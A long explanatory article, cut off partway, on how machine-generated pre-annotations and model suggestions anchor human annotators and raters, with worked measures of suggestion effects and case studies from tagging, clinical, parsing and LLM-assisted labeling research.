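# Detecting and limiting annotators' anchoring on machine suggestions

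## What machine suggestions do to a human judgment

Annotators attach labels, scores or preferences to data used to train or test machine-learning systems. They may mark the drug names in a medical note, decide whether a post is hateful, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. In many projects, a model first fills in a label, text span or value, called a pre-annotation, and a person then reviews it. The usual reason is speed. Another is that some outputs have become hard to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes giving human raters model-written critiques so that rater and model together outperform either alone. It also warns that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Such deference is hard to spot in the finished data because a label copied from the machine looks the same as one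 a person worked out.

### One label and one preference

In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on pre-annotation, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers extract greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen held a table of emissions by year and by "scope" (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 its purchased electricity, Scope 3 the rest of its value chain). A sentence above one table gave the 2020 Scope 3 emissions as 533, "according to the AI. Is this correct?" The worker ticked "correct" or "incorrect" and, in one version, typed the right value after ticking "incorrect". This is an accept-or-reject interface, which shows a suggestion and asks whether it is right instead of asking for a label. Without the suggestion, the worker would have to find the right row and column in the same table and type the value into an empty box. Experts had already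 annotated these tables in two rounds, and their values served as gold labels, the reference answers treated as correct.

Preference rating is different because often no expert can settle which of two answers is better. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes an unassisted version in which one hundred university annotators saw a question with two answers side by side, one from a model and one from a real user of a discussion platform, and picked the one they would rather endorse. The order was random, and nobody told them which answer came from the model. Blinding means hiding from raters which model, person or score is behind what they judge. A less careful design might show a reward score beside each answer, which is a number from a model trained to predict which output people prefer.

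*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which raters given machine suggestions chose differently from raters working alone. A user had asked whether studies had found bad effects of music. Both candidate replies made the same four points, but reply A ended with a question about a movie the user had watched, while reply B had a generic opening and closing paragraph. Three raters working alone all chose A, as had the original participant, whose preference served as the gold label. Three others saw candidate answers with short rationales by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, including the criticism that the movie question was out of place, and all chose B. Another three also chose B after working through sub-questions that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had answered in advance, ending with the verdict that B was better overall. Shi and colleagues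 selected this item because the raters' verdict had flipped, so it doesn't show how often that happens. The raters also never saw the earlier conversation, which may well have mentioned a movie, and B was a defensible choice given what they saw.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Annotation projects routinely report inter-annotator agreement, the degree to which different people give the same items the same labels. Cohen's kappa takes the share of items on which two annotators agree and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels and also works for ranks and numbers. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures agreement when one annotator's marks serve as the reference for another's. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients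 with Parkinson's disease* compares ten pairs of experts this way.

All three can be high even when every annotator is wrong. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement may overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same pre-annotations. But a rise in agreement does not prove that the suggestions did harm. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), the student groups that received label suggestions agreed with each other more and were also more accurate.

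### Useful influence and anchoring

People should sometimes change their minds when a machine shows them something. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters check the factual accuracy of sentences written by a model, with varying help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, some raters saw its search results and the passages it had quoted from the web, but not its verdict. Where the hidden verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for raters without help. Where it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time against 61.5%, a gap too small to treat as a real difference. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, accuracy rose further on the sentences it had got right but fell well below the unassisted level on those it had got wrong.

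Anchoring is the shift of a person's judgment toward a value they have seen, by more than the value's reliability justifies. The idea goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 work on judgment under uncertainty. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. For example, a worker might accept a suggested emissions figure for 2020 that is actually from 2019, even though the correct figure is visible in the next column.

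The key words in the definition of anchoring are "beyond what its reliability justifies", and an experiment can test that condition directly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see whether the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or not, so agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. Participants who saw agreement still followed the advice more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

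Counting how often people agree with the machine cannot reveal anchoring, because the machine may be right and the person may have reached the same answer alone. Yet agreement is a common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Eight report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure takes account of who was right.

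People who agree more often with a machine's right answers can also agree less often with its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with several kinds of support. Those who read explanations written by a language model agreed most often with its correct predictions (89.2%) and also recovered most often from its incorrect ones (47.5%).

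### The effect of a suggestion

A usable measure therefore has to compare judgments with and without the suggestion, and has to keep right and wrong suggestions apart. For a suggested label s:

effect of s = P(person gives s, when s is shown) − P(person gives s, when s is not shown)

For a right suggestion a positive effect is a gain in accuracy. For a wrong one it is damage.

In an invented example with two possible labels, a machine is right on 80 of every 100 items. Without its suggestions, people are correct 80% of the time, whether the machine is right or wrong. With its suggestions, they are correct on 95% of the items the machine gets right and 55% of the items it gets wrong.

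| Items (invented) | Correct without suggestion | Correct with suggestion | Effect of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where the machine is right | 64 | 76 | +15 points, toward the right label |
| 20 where the machine is wrong | 16 | 11 | +25 points, toward the wrong label |
| All 100 | 80 | 87 | |

Assisted labels are 87% correct, against 80% for unassisted ones, and the person and machine together are more accurate than either alone. But on the items the machine gets wrong, its suggestions only make the labels worse. A project manager looking at the bottom row would miss this and keep the suggestions switched on.

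Suggestions improve overall accuracy only if the machine is right often enough. If it is right on a share *a* of items, assisted accuracy is 0.95*a* + 0.55(1 − *a*), which equals the unassisted 0.80 when *a* is 0.625. Below a machine accuracy of 62.5%, people would do better without suggestions. In general, the break-even accuracy is the loss on wrong suggestions divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on right ones, here 25/(25 + 15). The calculation assumes that the gain and loss stay the same as the machine improves, which is doubtful because people may check a better machine less, and its remaining errors may be harder to catch.

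The same arithmetic explains Shi and colleagues' results on 3,957 safety-related questions, where the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. When raters saw candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right on its own and fell by 16.1 points, from 36.7% to 20.6%, on those it got wrong. With those effects, Sonnet would have to be right on 69% of the questions for overall human accuracy to break even. It was right on 65.3%, and overall human accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. With Gemini's sub-questions, the gain was 11.5 points and the loss 14.4, so the break-even point was 56%. Gemini was right about 63% of the time, and human accuracy rose to 64.5%. In both cases, overall accuracy changed by only a point or two even though raters corrected far fewer of the machine's errors.

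The errors that remain with suggestions are also more likely to match the machine's. In the invented example, people working alone make 20 errors per 100 items, 4 of which match the machine's. With suggestions they make 13, 9 of which match. This matters because many projects collect several labels per item and take a majority vote, which removes scattered errors far better than shared ones. If three people label each item and err independently within each row of the table, voting raises accuracy from 80% to about 90% without suggestions and from 87% to 91% with them, so the advantage of suggestions shrinks from 7 percentage points to about 1.

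Beck and colleagues define two further measures of how reviewers treat suggestions. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer lets stand, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that a reviewer changes or rejects. In the example, these are 45% and 5%. The acceptance rate, which is the share of all suggestions, right or wrong, that a reviewer leaves unchanged, is 85%.

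Undercorrection is easy to mistake for anchoring. People working alone would have given the wrong label on 20% of the same items, so only 25 of the 45 points are due to the suggestion. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 31% of the errors that they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules. All the workers saw suggestions, so we can't tell from this figure how many would have misread those tables unaided.

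Even the 25 points are not entirely due to anchoring. Someone who cannot check an item but knows that the machine is usually right has good reason to follow it, and will sometimes repeat its errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by defining reliance as the probability of taking the machine's answer when it differs from the person's own. It then compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divides their shortfall into a loss from following the machine too often or too seldom and a loss from following it on the wrong items.

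In the invented example, the person's own answer and the machine's differ on 32 items out of 100, and each is right on 16 of them. If suggestions only ever pull people toward them, people switched to the machine's answer on 12 of the 16 items where it was right and on 5 of the 16 where it was wrong, for a total of 17 switches when 16 would have been ideal. If the items contain enough information to settle every disagreement, a perfect judge would get 96 right, and one who followed the machine exactly 17 times could still get 95. Of the nine points between 96 and the actual 87, one is therefore lost by following too often and eight by following in the wrong places. Telling these annotators to trust the machine less would do little, because they need a way to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

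### What each kind of evidence can identify

The formula depends on what the same person would have answered on a different screen, which nobody can observe for a single judgment. The most direct substitute is an unassisted control, a set of items that people label without any suggestion. With random assignment and gold labels, the control identifies the effects of right and wrong suggestions separately. Without random assignment, the groups may differ in other ways. This limits the figures from Shi and colleagues, who ran each condition as a separate study and whose records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned. They also found that unequal panel sizes can distort the comparison. On one dataset, leftover data gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question, while the assisted groups had three. The larger panel's vote was more accurate only because of the extra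 answers, and this reversed the apparent effect of assistance until they removed those answers. On subjective tasks, which have no gold labels, a control can still show that labels moved toward the machine's, but not whether they got better or worse.

A planted error is a deliberately wrong suggestion, or a deliberate omission, that researchers insert to see whether reviewers catch it. Planted errors provide enough wrong suggestions to study even when the real machine rarely errs, and they measure undercorrection directly. However, they make the error rate artificial. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the scores were wrong. Researchers can also compare an accept-or-reject interface with labeling from scratch. This comparison is more practical because it measures the effect of the whole change of interface, but it doesn't separate the effect of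 the information in the suggestion from the effect of how easy it is to click "correct".

In a judge-first workflow, the person records a judgment before seeing the suggestion and may then revise it. Annotation projects use this as a safeguard. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for example, annotators labeled speakers' attributes in several languages and saw the model's output only after their first decision. Researchers use the workflow because it reveals which individual answers changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes, in which people who were initially right either keep their answer or switch after wrong advice, and people who were initially wrong either accept or reject right advice. For numerical answers, the "weight of advice" in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) measures how far someone moved toward the suggested value.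 Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis use some version of this two-step design. Ordinary pre-annotation shows the suggestion from the start, and people who have already committed to an answer may resist a suggestion more, so two-step studies may understate how much suggestions influence everyday labeling.

Selective display means showing suggestions only on items where the model is confident. This raises the accuracy of the suggestions shown, as the break-even calculation recommends. Measuring their effect on annotators requires withholding suggestions from some confident cases, because those cases are usually easier than the rest and the two groups can't be compared directly. Researchers can isolate the effect of a model's name or a score by comparing a blinded display with an open display of the same content. Acceptance and timing logs take almost no effort to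 collect and can be used to identify a reviewer who approves everything within seconds, but without gold labels or a control, they can't be used to determine whether a suggestion deserved approval.

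## Assisted and unassisted labeling compared where a right answer exists

To compare assisted labels with an unassisted control, researchers have people correct machine suggestions on one set of items and label a similar set from scratch. They score both sets against gold labels and usually time the work. A difference between the sets can also come from practice, from harder texts in one set, or from gold labels that are already biased toward the machine's suggestions.

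### Practice, memory and counterbalancing

In the paper on *tagtog*, a web tool for marking gene names, an expert curator annotated 20 documents by hand in 6 hours 34 minutes, then corrected the tool's output on another 20 in 4 hours 5 minutes. The manual set came first because the tool learned from it. The curator had more practice by the second set, and those documents may have been easier, so the suggestions may not account for all of the 1.6-fold speed-up. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), the five annotators also labeled sentences from scratch, taken from Brazilian television news, before correcting machine labels on new sentences.

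In a counterbalanced design, half the annotators label set A with suggestions and set B without, and the other half do the reverse. Each set gets both kinds of labels, so a difference in difficulty between the sets doesn't bias the comparison. Nobody sees the same document twice, so annotators can't repeat answers they remember. If researchers also vary whether annotators start with or without suggestions, the effect of practice roughly cancels out.

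A control group that never sees suggestions serves a similar purpose, since any speed it gains over the same weeks must come from something other than the suggestions. A cheaper option is to end with another unassisted round. In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, participants first worked on 52 sections of drug labels without help, then on 52 where software had marked the drug names. Next came 53 sections where it had also marked the interactions, and finally 48 without help again. Comparing the first and last rounds gives an estimate of learning, but that estimate mixes ordinary practice with any habits people picked up from the suggestions. If those habits persist, they also contaminate the unassisted half of a counterbalanced study.

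### Gold labels that began as machine output

Many projects make their gold labels by correcting a machine's draft. Suppose a machine labels 90 of 100 items correctly, and the people who make the gold labels overlook three of its ten errors. Someone who then labels all 100 items correctly from scratch scores 97, while someone who corrects the same draft and overlooks the same three errors scores 100. The machine itself scores 93 instead of 90. Readers can't tell from the scores alone that the less accurate annotator ranked higher.

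Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, faced this problem when evaluating a language model that extracts cancer data from pathology reports. Two pathologists labeled 893 reports starting from the model's drafts, and a third settled their disagreements. The model scored 92.0% against the resulting labels. To check whether the drafts had biased those labels, the two pathologists also labeled 196 of the reports without drafts. Cohen's kappa differed between the two conditions by 0.015 on average, with a median difference of zero. Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

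That is useful evidence, and more checking than many projects do. But the same people labeled the same reports with and without drafts, so memory may have made the two sets of labels more similar. When the drafts are mostly right, the average change in kappa is also insensitive to a rise in overlooked errors, because those errors would affect only a small share of the labels. A more sensitive test would compare the two conditions only on the entries where the draft was wrong.

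*BioInfer*, a collection of biomedical sentences with hand-annotated grammatical structure, avoided the problem by using no machine draft. Parsers, the programs that analyze this structure, performed poorly on biomedical text, and working by hand also kept the parsers' systematic errors out of the data. Two annotators worked independently on each batch and then discussed their differences, which takes far more labor than correcting a draft.

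### Part-of-speech tags

Early results favored pre-annotation. A 1993 paper on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, reported that tagging words by hand took twice as long as correcting a tagger's output. Manual tagging also produced twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors. The tagger mislabeled 7 to 9% of words.

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, asked how accurate the tagger has to be. A part-of-speech tag marks a word as, for example, a noun, an adjective or a past participle, and the Penn Treebank uses 36 such tags. They trained the same program on between 10 and 37,990 sentences to produce eight taggers with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators who knew linguistics but had little experience with this tagset then annotated other sentences from the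 treebank in a plain text editor. In one experiment, the researchers picked a tagger at random for each sentence so that the annotators' improvement with practice would not favor any of the eight.

Labeling ten sentences from scratch took one annotator about 7.5 minutes and the other 11.5. With the best tagger, both needed about 2.5. Only the worst tagger slowed the work significantly compared with the others. Fort and Sagot suggest that as few as 50 training sentences, enough for 81.6% accuracy, could produce a useful tagger for a language that doesn't have one.

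Their reason is that an annotator has to read every sentence however good the tagger is, so once errors are few enough, reading takes most of the time. But each annotator corrected only two blocks of ten sentences per tagger. A block held roughly 200 words and punctuation marks, of which the best tagger would get about 7 wrong and the 81.6% tagger about 38. At three seconds per correction, the extra errors would add a minute and a half to a job of two and a half minutes. An experiment this small could miss a difference that large.

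To look for bias, Fort and Sagot had both annotators tag 50 sentences from scratch and later correct machine tags on the same sentences. The best tagger supplied the tags for half of the sentences, and a tagger with 81.6% accuracy supplied the rest.

| Annotator and tagger | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy when correcting the tagger |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator, 96.4% tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
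| Less accurate annotator, 96.4% tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| More accurate annotator, 81.6% tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator, 81.6% tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The best tagger was more accurate than the weaker annotator but less accurate than the stronger one, which probably explains why it helped only the weaker one. The drop from 98.1% to 95.8% is more worrying because the stronger annotator had already tagged those sentences correctly once, though it is only about 12 more errors among 523 words and punctuation marks. Fort and Sagot thought the errors so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they concentrated better without pre-annotation, but they felt that manual work left more room for oversights.

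Fort and Sagot also found that the stronger annotator made scattered mistakes when labeling from scratch and more systematic ones when working from the best tagger's suggestions. The systematic mistakes were typically adjective tags on past participles, an error the tagger itself tended to make.

Fort and Sagot's reference has the weakness described above, because the Penn Treebank's annotators made its tags by correcting an earlier tagger's output. Fort and Sagot judged some of the stronger annotator's unassisted work to be better than the reference. Their own taggers were also trained on the treebank, so they may have learned its mistakes. If so, annotators who accepted the taggers' suggestions would have scored as more accurate than they were.

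### Clinical names

In part-of-speech tagging, every word gets a tag, so an annotator correcting the machine's tags has no untagged words to overlook. But when the task is to mark diseases or drugs in a clinical text, the machine may miss a name entirely, and the annotator still has to read everything to find it. Fort and Sagot recall earlier work in their field in which annotators overlooked names that the software had not marked. If annotators finish such a task faster with machine suggestions, they may have found names more quickly, or they may have stopped looking for the missing ones.

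In *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (2012), Lingren, Deleger and colleagues used two dictionary-based methods to mark diagnoses, signs and symptoms in 900 trial announcements and 1,655 clinical notes. Pre-annotation saved 2.89% to 29.1% of the time per marked name without reducing agreement or the annotators' performance. Their 2014 journal article on trial announcements reported savings of 13.85% to 21.5%, according to *Learning for Biomedical Information Extraction* (2016), a review of the field. These savings are modest compared with those for part-of-speech tags. A likely reason is that a dictionary lookup spares the annotator some marking but little of the reading.

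Other clinical studies disagree about whether machine assistance saves time. The same review describes a 2014 experiment by South and colleagues on removing patients' identifying details from records, in which assistance did not significantly reduce time or improve quality for most types of detail. It also describes RapTAT, a tool that kept learning from annotators' corrections and cut annotation time by up to 50% on 401 notes. *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018) cites a study in which two annotators who received a medical name-finder's output worked more slowly than two who did not. Its own experiment found more correct labels with pre-annotation but no significant difference in time. That experiment compared two annotation programs, so the interface may have contributed to the result.

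Setting up pre-annotation also takes time. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which describes a collection of 2,100 pathology reports, found that pre-annotation made annotators faster with little change in quality. But the team first had to adapt an existing tool to Australian names and identifiers. The paper argues that the comparison should include this work, which could cancel the saving on a small collection.

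### Syntactic trees

In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues describe a better-controlled experiment that they ran while preparing to annotate two million words of Czech for dependency syntax. For each word, the annotator picks the word it depends on, called its head, and one of 25 labels for the relation, such as subject or object. The suggestions came from a parser that gets about 91% of these head-and-label pairs right on similar text.

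Four annotators, working in two fixed pairs, annotated eight texts of 1,250 words each, similar in sentence length and structure. One pair corrected the parser's output on a text while the other annotated it from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles on the next text. They did this under four conditions: with no other help, with automatic checks that flag rule violations, with an existing annotation of each sentence's meaning on screen, and with both aids. No annotator saw the same text twice.

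With no other help, annotators chose the right head for 96.5% of words whether they started from the parser's output or from scratch. They got both head and label right for 95.0% of words with the parser and 94.5% without, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement on labels (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.96 to 0.99 with the parser. Mikulová and colleagues think this may be because the parser influenced both annotators in a pair, and they conclude that pre-annotation improved consistency without hurting quality. When annotators had both other aids, agreement on labels was 0.99 with or without the parser. The aids improved accuracy more than the parser did, raising it to 96.6% for corrected texts and 96.8% for texts annotated from scratch.

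Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as correcting the parser's output. That figure appears to be an average of individual ratios, which gives extra weight to one very fast corrector. The ratio of total times is about 1.4. Across the four conditions, the annotator who gained most from the parser took 2.4 times as long from scratch, while two others took only 1.1 to 1.2 times as long. For the whole two-million-word project, Mikulová and colleagues estimated about 3,400 hours of work with the parser and both aids, compared with 5,400 hours with no help.

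The accuracy result suggests that the finished data is sound, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, because the scores combine the parser's right and wrong suggestions. If the parser is wrong on 9% of words and its suggestions make annotators miss an additional 5% of those errors, overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, which is too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

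The gold labels also depended on the experiment's own annotations. The researchers compared all four annotations of each text, two made with the parser and two without, and had the people who wrote the guidelines settle the differences. Both methods therefore contributed equally to the gold labels, which is much fairer than creating them by correcting a draft. But an error that all four annotators made would count as correct.

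### Suggestions from a mediocre model

Taggers and parsers are usually right, but *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a task where the model was often wrong and experts agreed with one another only moderately. German university students had diagnosed fictional patients, or fictional pupils with behavioral problems, and explained their reasoning in short texts. Experts marked the passages where a student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated it or drew a conclusion. The model's F1 score was 0.63 on the medical texts and 0.55 on the teaching texts.

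The experts had already annotated many such texts without help, so the researchers had a baseline for each expert. Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts then began to see the model's suggestions, with instructions to accept only what they would have marked anyway. The other two in each field served as controls and never saw suggestions. Schulz and colleagues measured how closely each group agreed with the model's output, including output that nobody had seen. The table gives the difference between the groups in Krippendorff's alpha. A positive number means that the experts with suggestions agreed more closely with the model.

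| Field | Before any suggestions | While suggestions were on | First withdrawal | Second withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.02 | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Teaching | +0.03 | +0.08 to +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.00 |

Both groups of experts labeled more like the model when they saw its suggestions. Once the suggestions were removed, this effect disappeared among the teaching experts but partly remained among the medical experts, who may have absorbed the model's way of dividing up a text. However, there were only two medical controls, so a change in one person's habits could produce the same pattern, and agreement between the two was already falling before the suggestions were first withdrawn.

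Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible. Their best argument is that an expert with suggestions and an expert without them agreed about as well as two experts without them, which would be unlikely if suggestions had changed the labels much. But they did not score the two groups against independent gold labels, so the results don't show whether the experts moved toward the model's right answers or its wrong ones. The gold labels for the new texts came from majority votes and meetings, and in medicine the three experts who had seen the same suggestions could form a majority by themselves.

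Medical experts with suggestions became 35% faster than in their earlier work, but the controls also became 21% faster. In teaching, the figures were 20% and 11%. Without controls, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the suggestions, when more than half of it probably came from practice. The differences between the groups are still rough, because one medical control sped up by 36% and the other slowed down by 6%.

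### Do the gains hold with language models?

Recent studies give only a partial answer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's emotion and sentiment labels on 40 text fragments and later assigned labels without seeing the model's. Working without them took about 50% longer, and agreement was slightly lower. The total minutes in the Czech experiment give a similar ratio of 1.4. But emotion labels have no right answer to score against, and the sample is too small to establish how much time the model's labels save. Chow and colleagues have gold labels and a condition without drafts, but they compare agreement, not time.

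The older speed gains look plausible for language models, but these studies do not establish that better suggestions have made them larger. The gains are also probably limited, because annotators have to read the text even when there are no errors to fix. Fort and Sagot describe a 2008 experiment in which curators extracted protein interactions from scientific papers. Perfect pre-annotation reduced their time by just over a third, and imperfect pre-annotation by a little under a quarter.

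### What decides the saving

Fort and Sagot's split between reading and correcting can be written as a formula. Let *r* be the time needed to read an item and judge the suggestion, *c* the extra time needed to fix a wrong suggestion, and *a* the share of suggestions that are right. Then, on average:

time per item with suggestions = *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suggestions save time when their accuracy is above the break-even value of 1 − (*t* − *r*)/*c*, where *t* is the time needed to label the item from scratch.

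In an invented example, labeling an item from scratch takes 10 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 6, and fixing a wrong one takes another 8. Suggestions save time if more than 50% of them are right. If a fix takes 20 seconds, because the annotator has to delete a marked passage, select the right one and choose a new label, the break-even point rises to 80%. If a fix still takes 8 seconds but checking takes 9, the break-even point is 87.5%. Checking is slow whenever it means redoing most of the work, as it did with the emissions figures.

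Schulz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which suggestions began to save time at about 50% accuracy for labeling names and 55% for annotating syntax. These thresholds depend on the task and interface. In their own study, experts accepted only 54 to 56% of the suggestions, but many of the rejected ones were wrong only in their boundaries. Such a suggestion may still save time if the annotator can adjust the boundary, but much less if they have to reject it and start again.

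The formula treats checking time as fixed, but annotators can change it. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff compared three ways of pre-annotating an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. Better suggestions can therefore save time both by leaving fewer errors to correct and by leading annotators to check less carefully, though less careful checking may let more of the remaining errors through.

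Skill affects both the time saved and the quality of the result. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, the slower annotator saved nine minutes per block and the faster one five. In the Czech experiment, however, the person who gained most was already one of the two fastest when labeling from scratch. *Egas*, a paper on a tool for curating biomedical texts, reports that automatic annotation made three of four curators between 1.5 and 4 times as fast. Because results vary this widely, an average from two or four people is a poor guide to what another team would save.

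An annotator's skill matters for accuracy mainly relative to the machine's. Fort and Sagot cite a 2009 study of Hindi and Bangla in which pre-annotation influenced untrained annotators more than trained ones. This influence can help when the machine labels more accurately than they do. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a carefully prepared language model labeled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher. Trainees who followed such a model would probably make fewer errors. The senior researcher might save time, but would still have to check closely to improve on the model's labels.

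## Assisted and unassisted labeling compared on subjective tasks

On many annotation tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is abusive or which worry a speaker is expressing, two careful people can differ without either making a mistake. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the annotator or the machine is right more often. NLPerspectives' *Call for Papers* for a 2026 workshop on such tasks describes a field that until recently assumed a single true label and now increasingly works on questions with several equally valid answers. Belcavello and colleagues give an example from labeling word meanings. In a sentence about children who "started going to school this year", "school" can be the place they travel to or the activity they begin. Scoring either choice as an error would only show whose reading was used as the gold label.

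### Measures that need no right answer

Without gold labels, researchers can still measure how suggestions affect annotators' labels. They can compare the distribution of labels with and without suggestions. They can also measure how often annotators' labels match the machine's, including on unassisted items where nobody saw the machine's labels, and how often annotators disagree on the same item.

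One of these measures can change while the others don't. If an annotator moves a label from one comment to another because the machine suggested it there, the overlap with the machine's labels rises but the label counts stay the same. Agreement between annotators can also rise without the machine influencing them, for instance as they get used to the guidelines.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that disagreement on contested tasks such as hate speech detection can carry information, though people often treat it as a sign of poor annotation. If three in ten readers find a comment hateful but the dataset records a unanimous "not hateful", the disagreement is lost, and a model trained on that dataset may be too confident about similar comments.

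### GPT-4's tags on conversation excerpts

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which crowdworkers labeled 200 excerpts from recorded conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York City. Community workers had written the codebook, a list of 20 labels under seven themes, and annotators ticked every label that applied. Five people labeled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

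The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's tags listed under each excerpt, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the tags already highlighted in the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the listed-tags condition with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, which had their own control group. They report 410 annotators in the preprint but 350 in the abstract of the conference version. The lower figure matches the design of seven groups of 50 people with 20 excerpts each.

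Overlap here means the share of GPT-4's tags that the crowd also chose.

| Votes needed for a label to count | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions (range over the three displays) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted tags produced the most unanimous votes. With Llama's suggestions, the crowd chose 65% of Llama's tags by majority.

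The majority figures probably overstate the effect on any one person, because a modest change in individual votes can reverse many three-to-two decisions. The table allows a rough estimate of the individual effect. If it had a row for every threshold from one vote to five, each column would add up to the average number of votes a GPT-4 tag received. The two missing rows must lie between the "at least 3" figure and 100%. Dividing the lowest and highest possible totals by five gives the range for one annotator. An unassisted annotator chose a given GPT-4 tag between 30% and 54% of the time, and an assisted one between 65% and 78%.

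GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. The label "basing decisions on data" was for people who mentioned research or evidence as a factor in their vaccine decision. The unassisted crowd gave it to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives. The crowd that saw GPT-4's listed tags gave it to 19, which tied it for second place. GPT-4's F1 score on this label was 0.36 against the unassisted crowd and 0.81 against the assisted one. Those scores fit the counts only if GPT-4 suggested the label for 18 excerpts, including all 4 that the unassisted crowd picked. The assisted crowd must then have approved 15 of the 18 and added 4 others. These overlap scores don't show whether the extra excerpts really mention evidence.

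The suggestions also made the model look better. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of the crowd that had seen its listed tags, though its output was the same both times. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The gains tended to be largest on the labels where the model and the unassisted crowd had differed most. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support", but stayed at 0.81 for "discussion of post-pandemic future". A team that tests a model on labels the model helped to make would therefore miss the labels on which it applies the codebook differently from people.

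The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 78 to 79 with GPT-4's listed tags and 66 with its highlighted tags. But the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions on every excerpt. This extra work may explain much of the 12-second gap for highlighted tags, but it seems less likely to account for the full 24 seconds for listed tags.

Annotators liked the suggestions, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2, and reported understanding the task better than the control group did. Both groups failed comprehension checks at about the same rate, 11.6% overall. Those checks used labels that at least 13 of 15 people had agreed on beforehand, so they can detect inattention but not a shift in judgment on the harder excerpts. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and annotators might be right to follow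 a stronger model's tags more often.

### Experts, and whether a warning helps

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that annotators who know the subject might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. Smaller studies of experts give little support for this. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. For each of four transcripts, one expert worked with GPT-4's suggestions and another worked without them. Cohen's kappa between expert and model averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It rose on every transcript, by 0.09 to 0.48.

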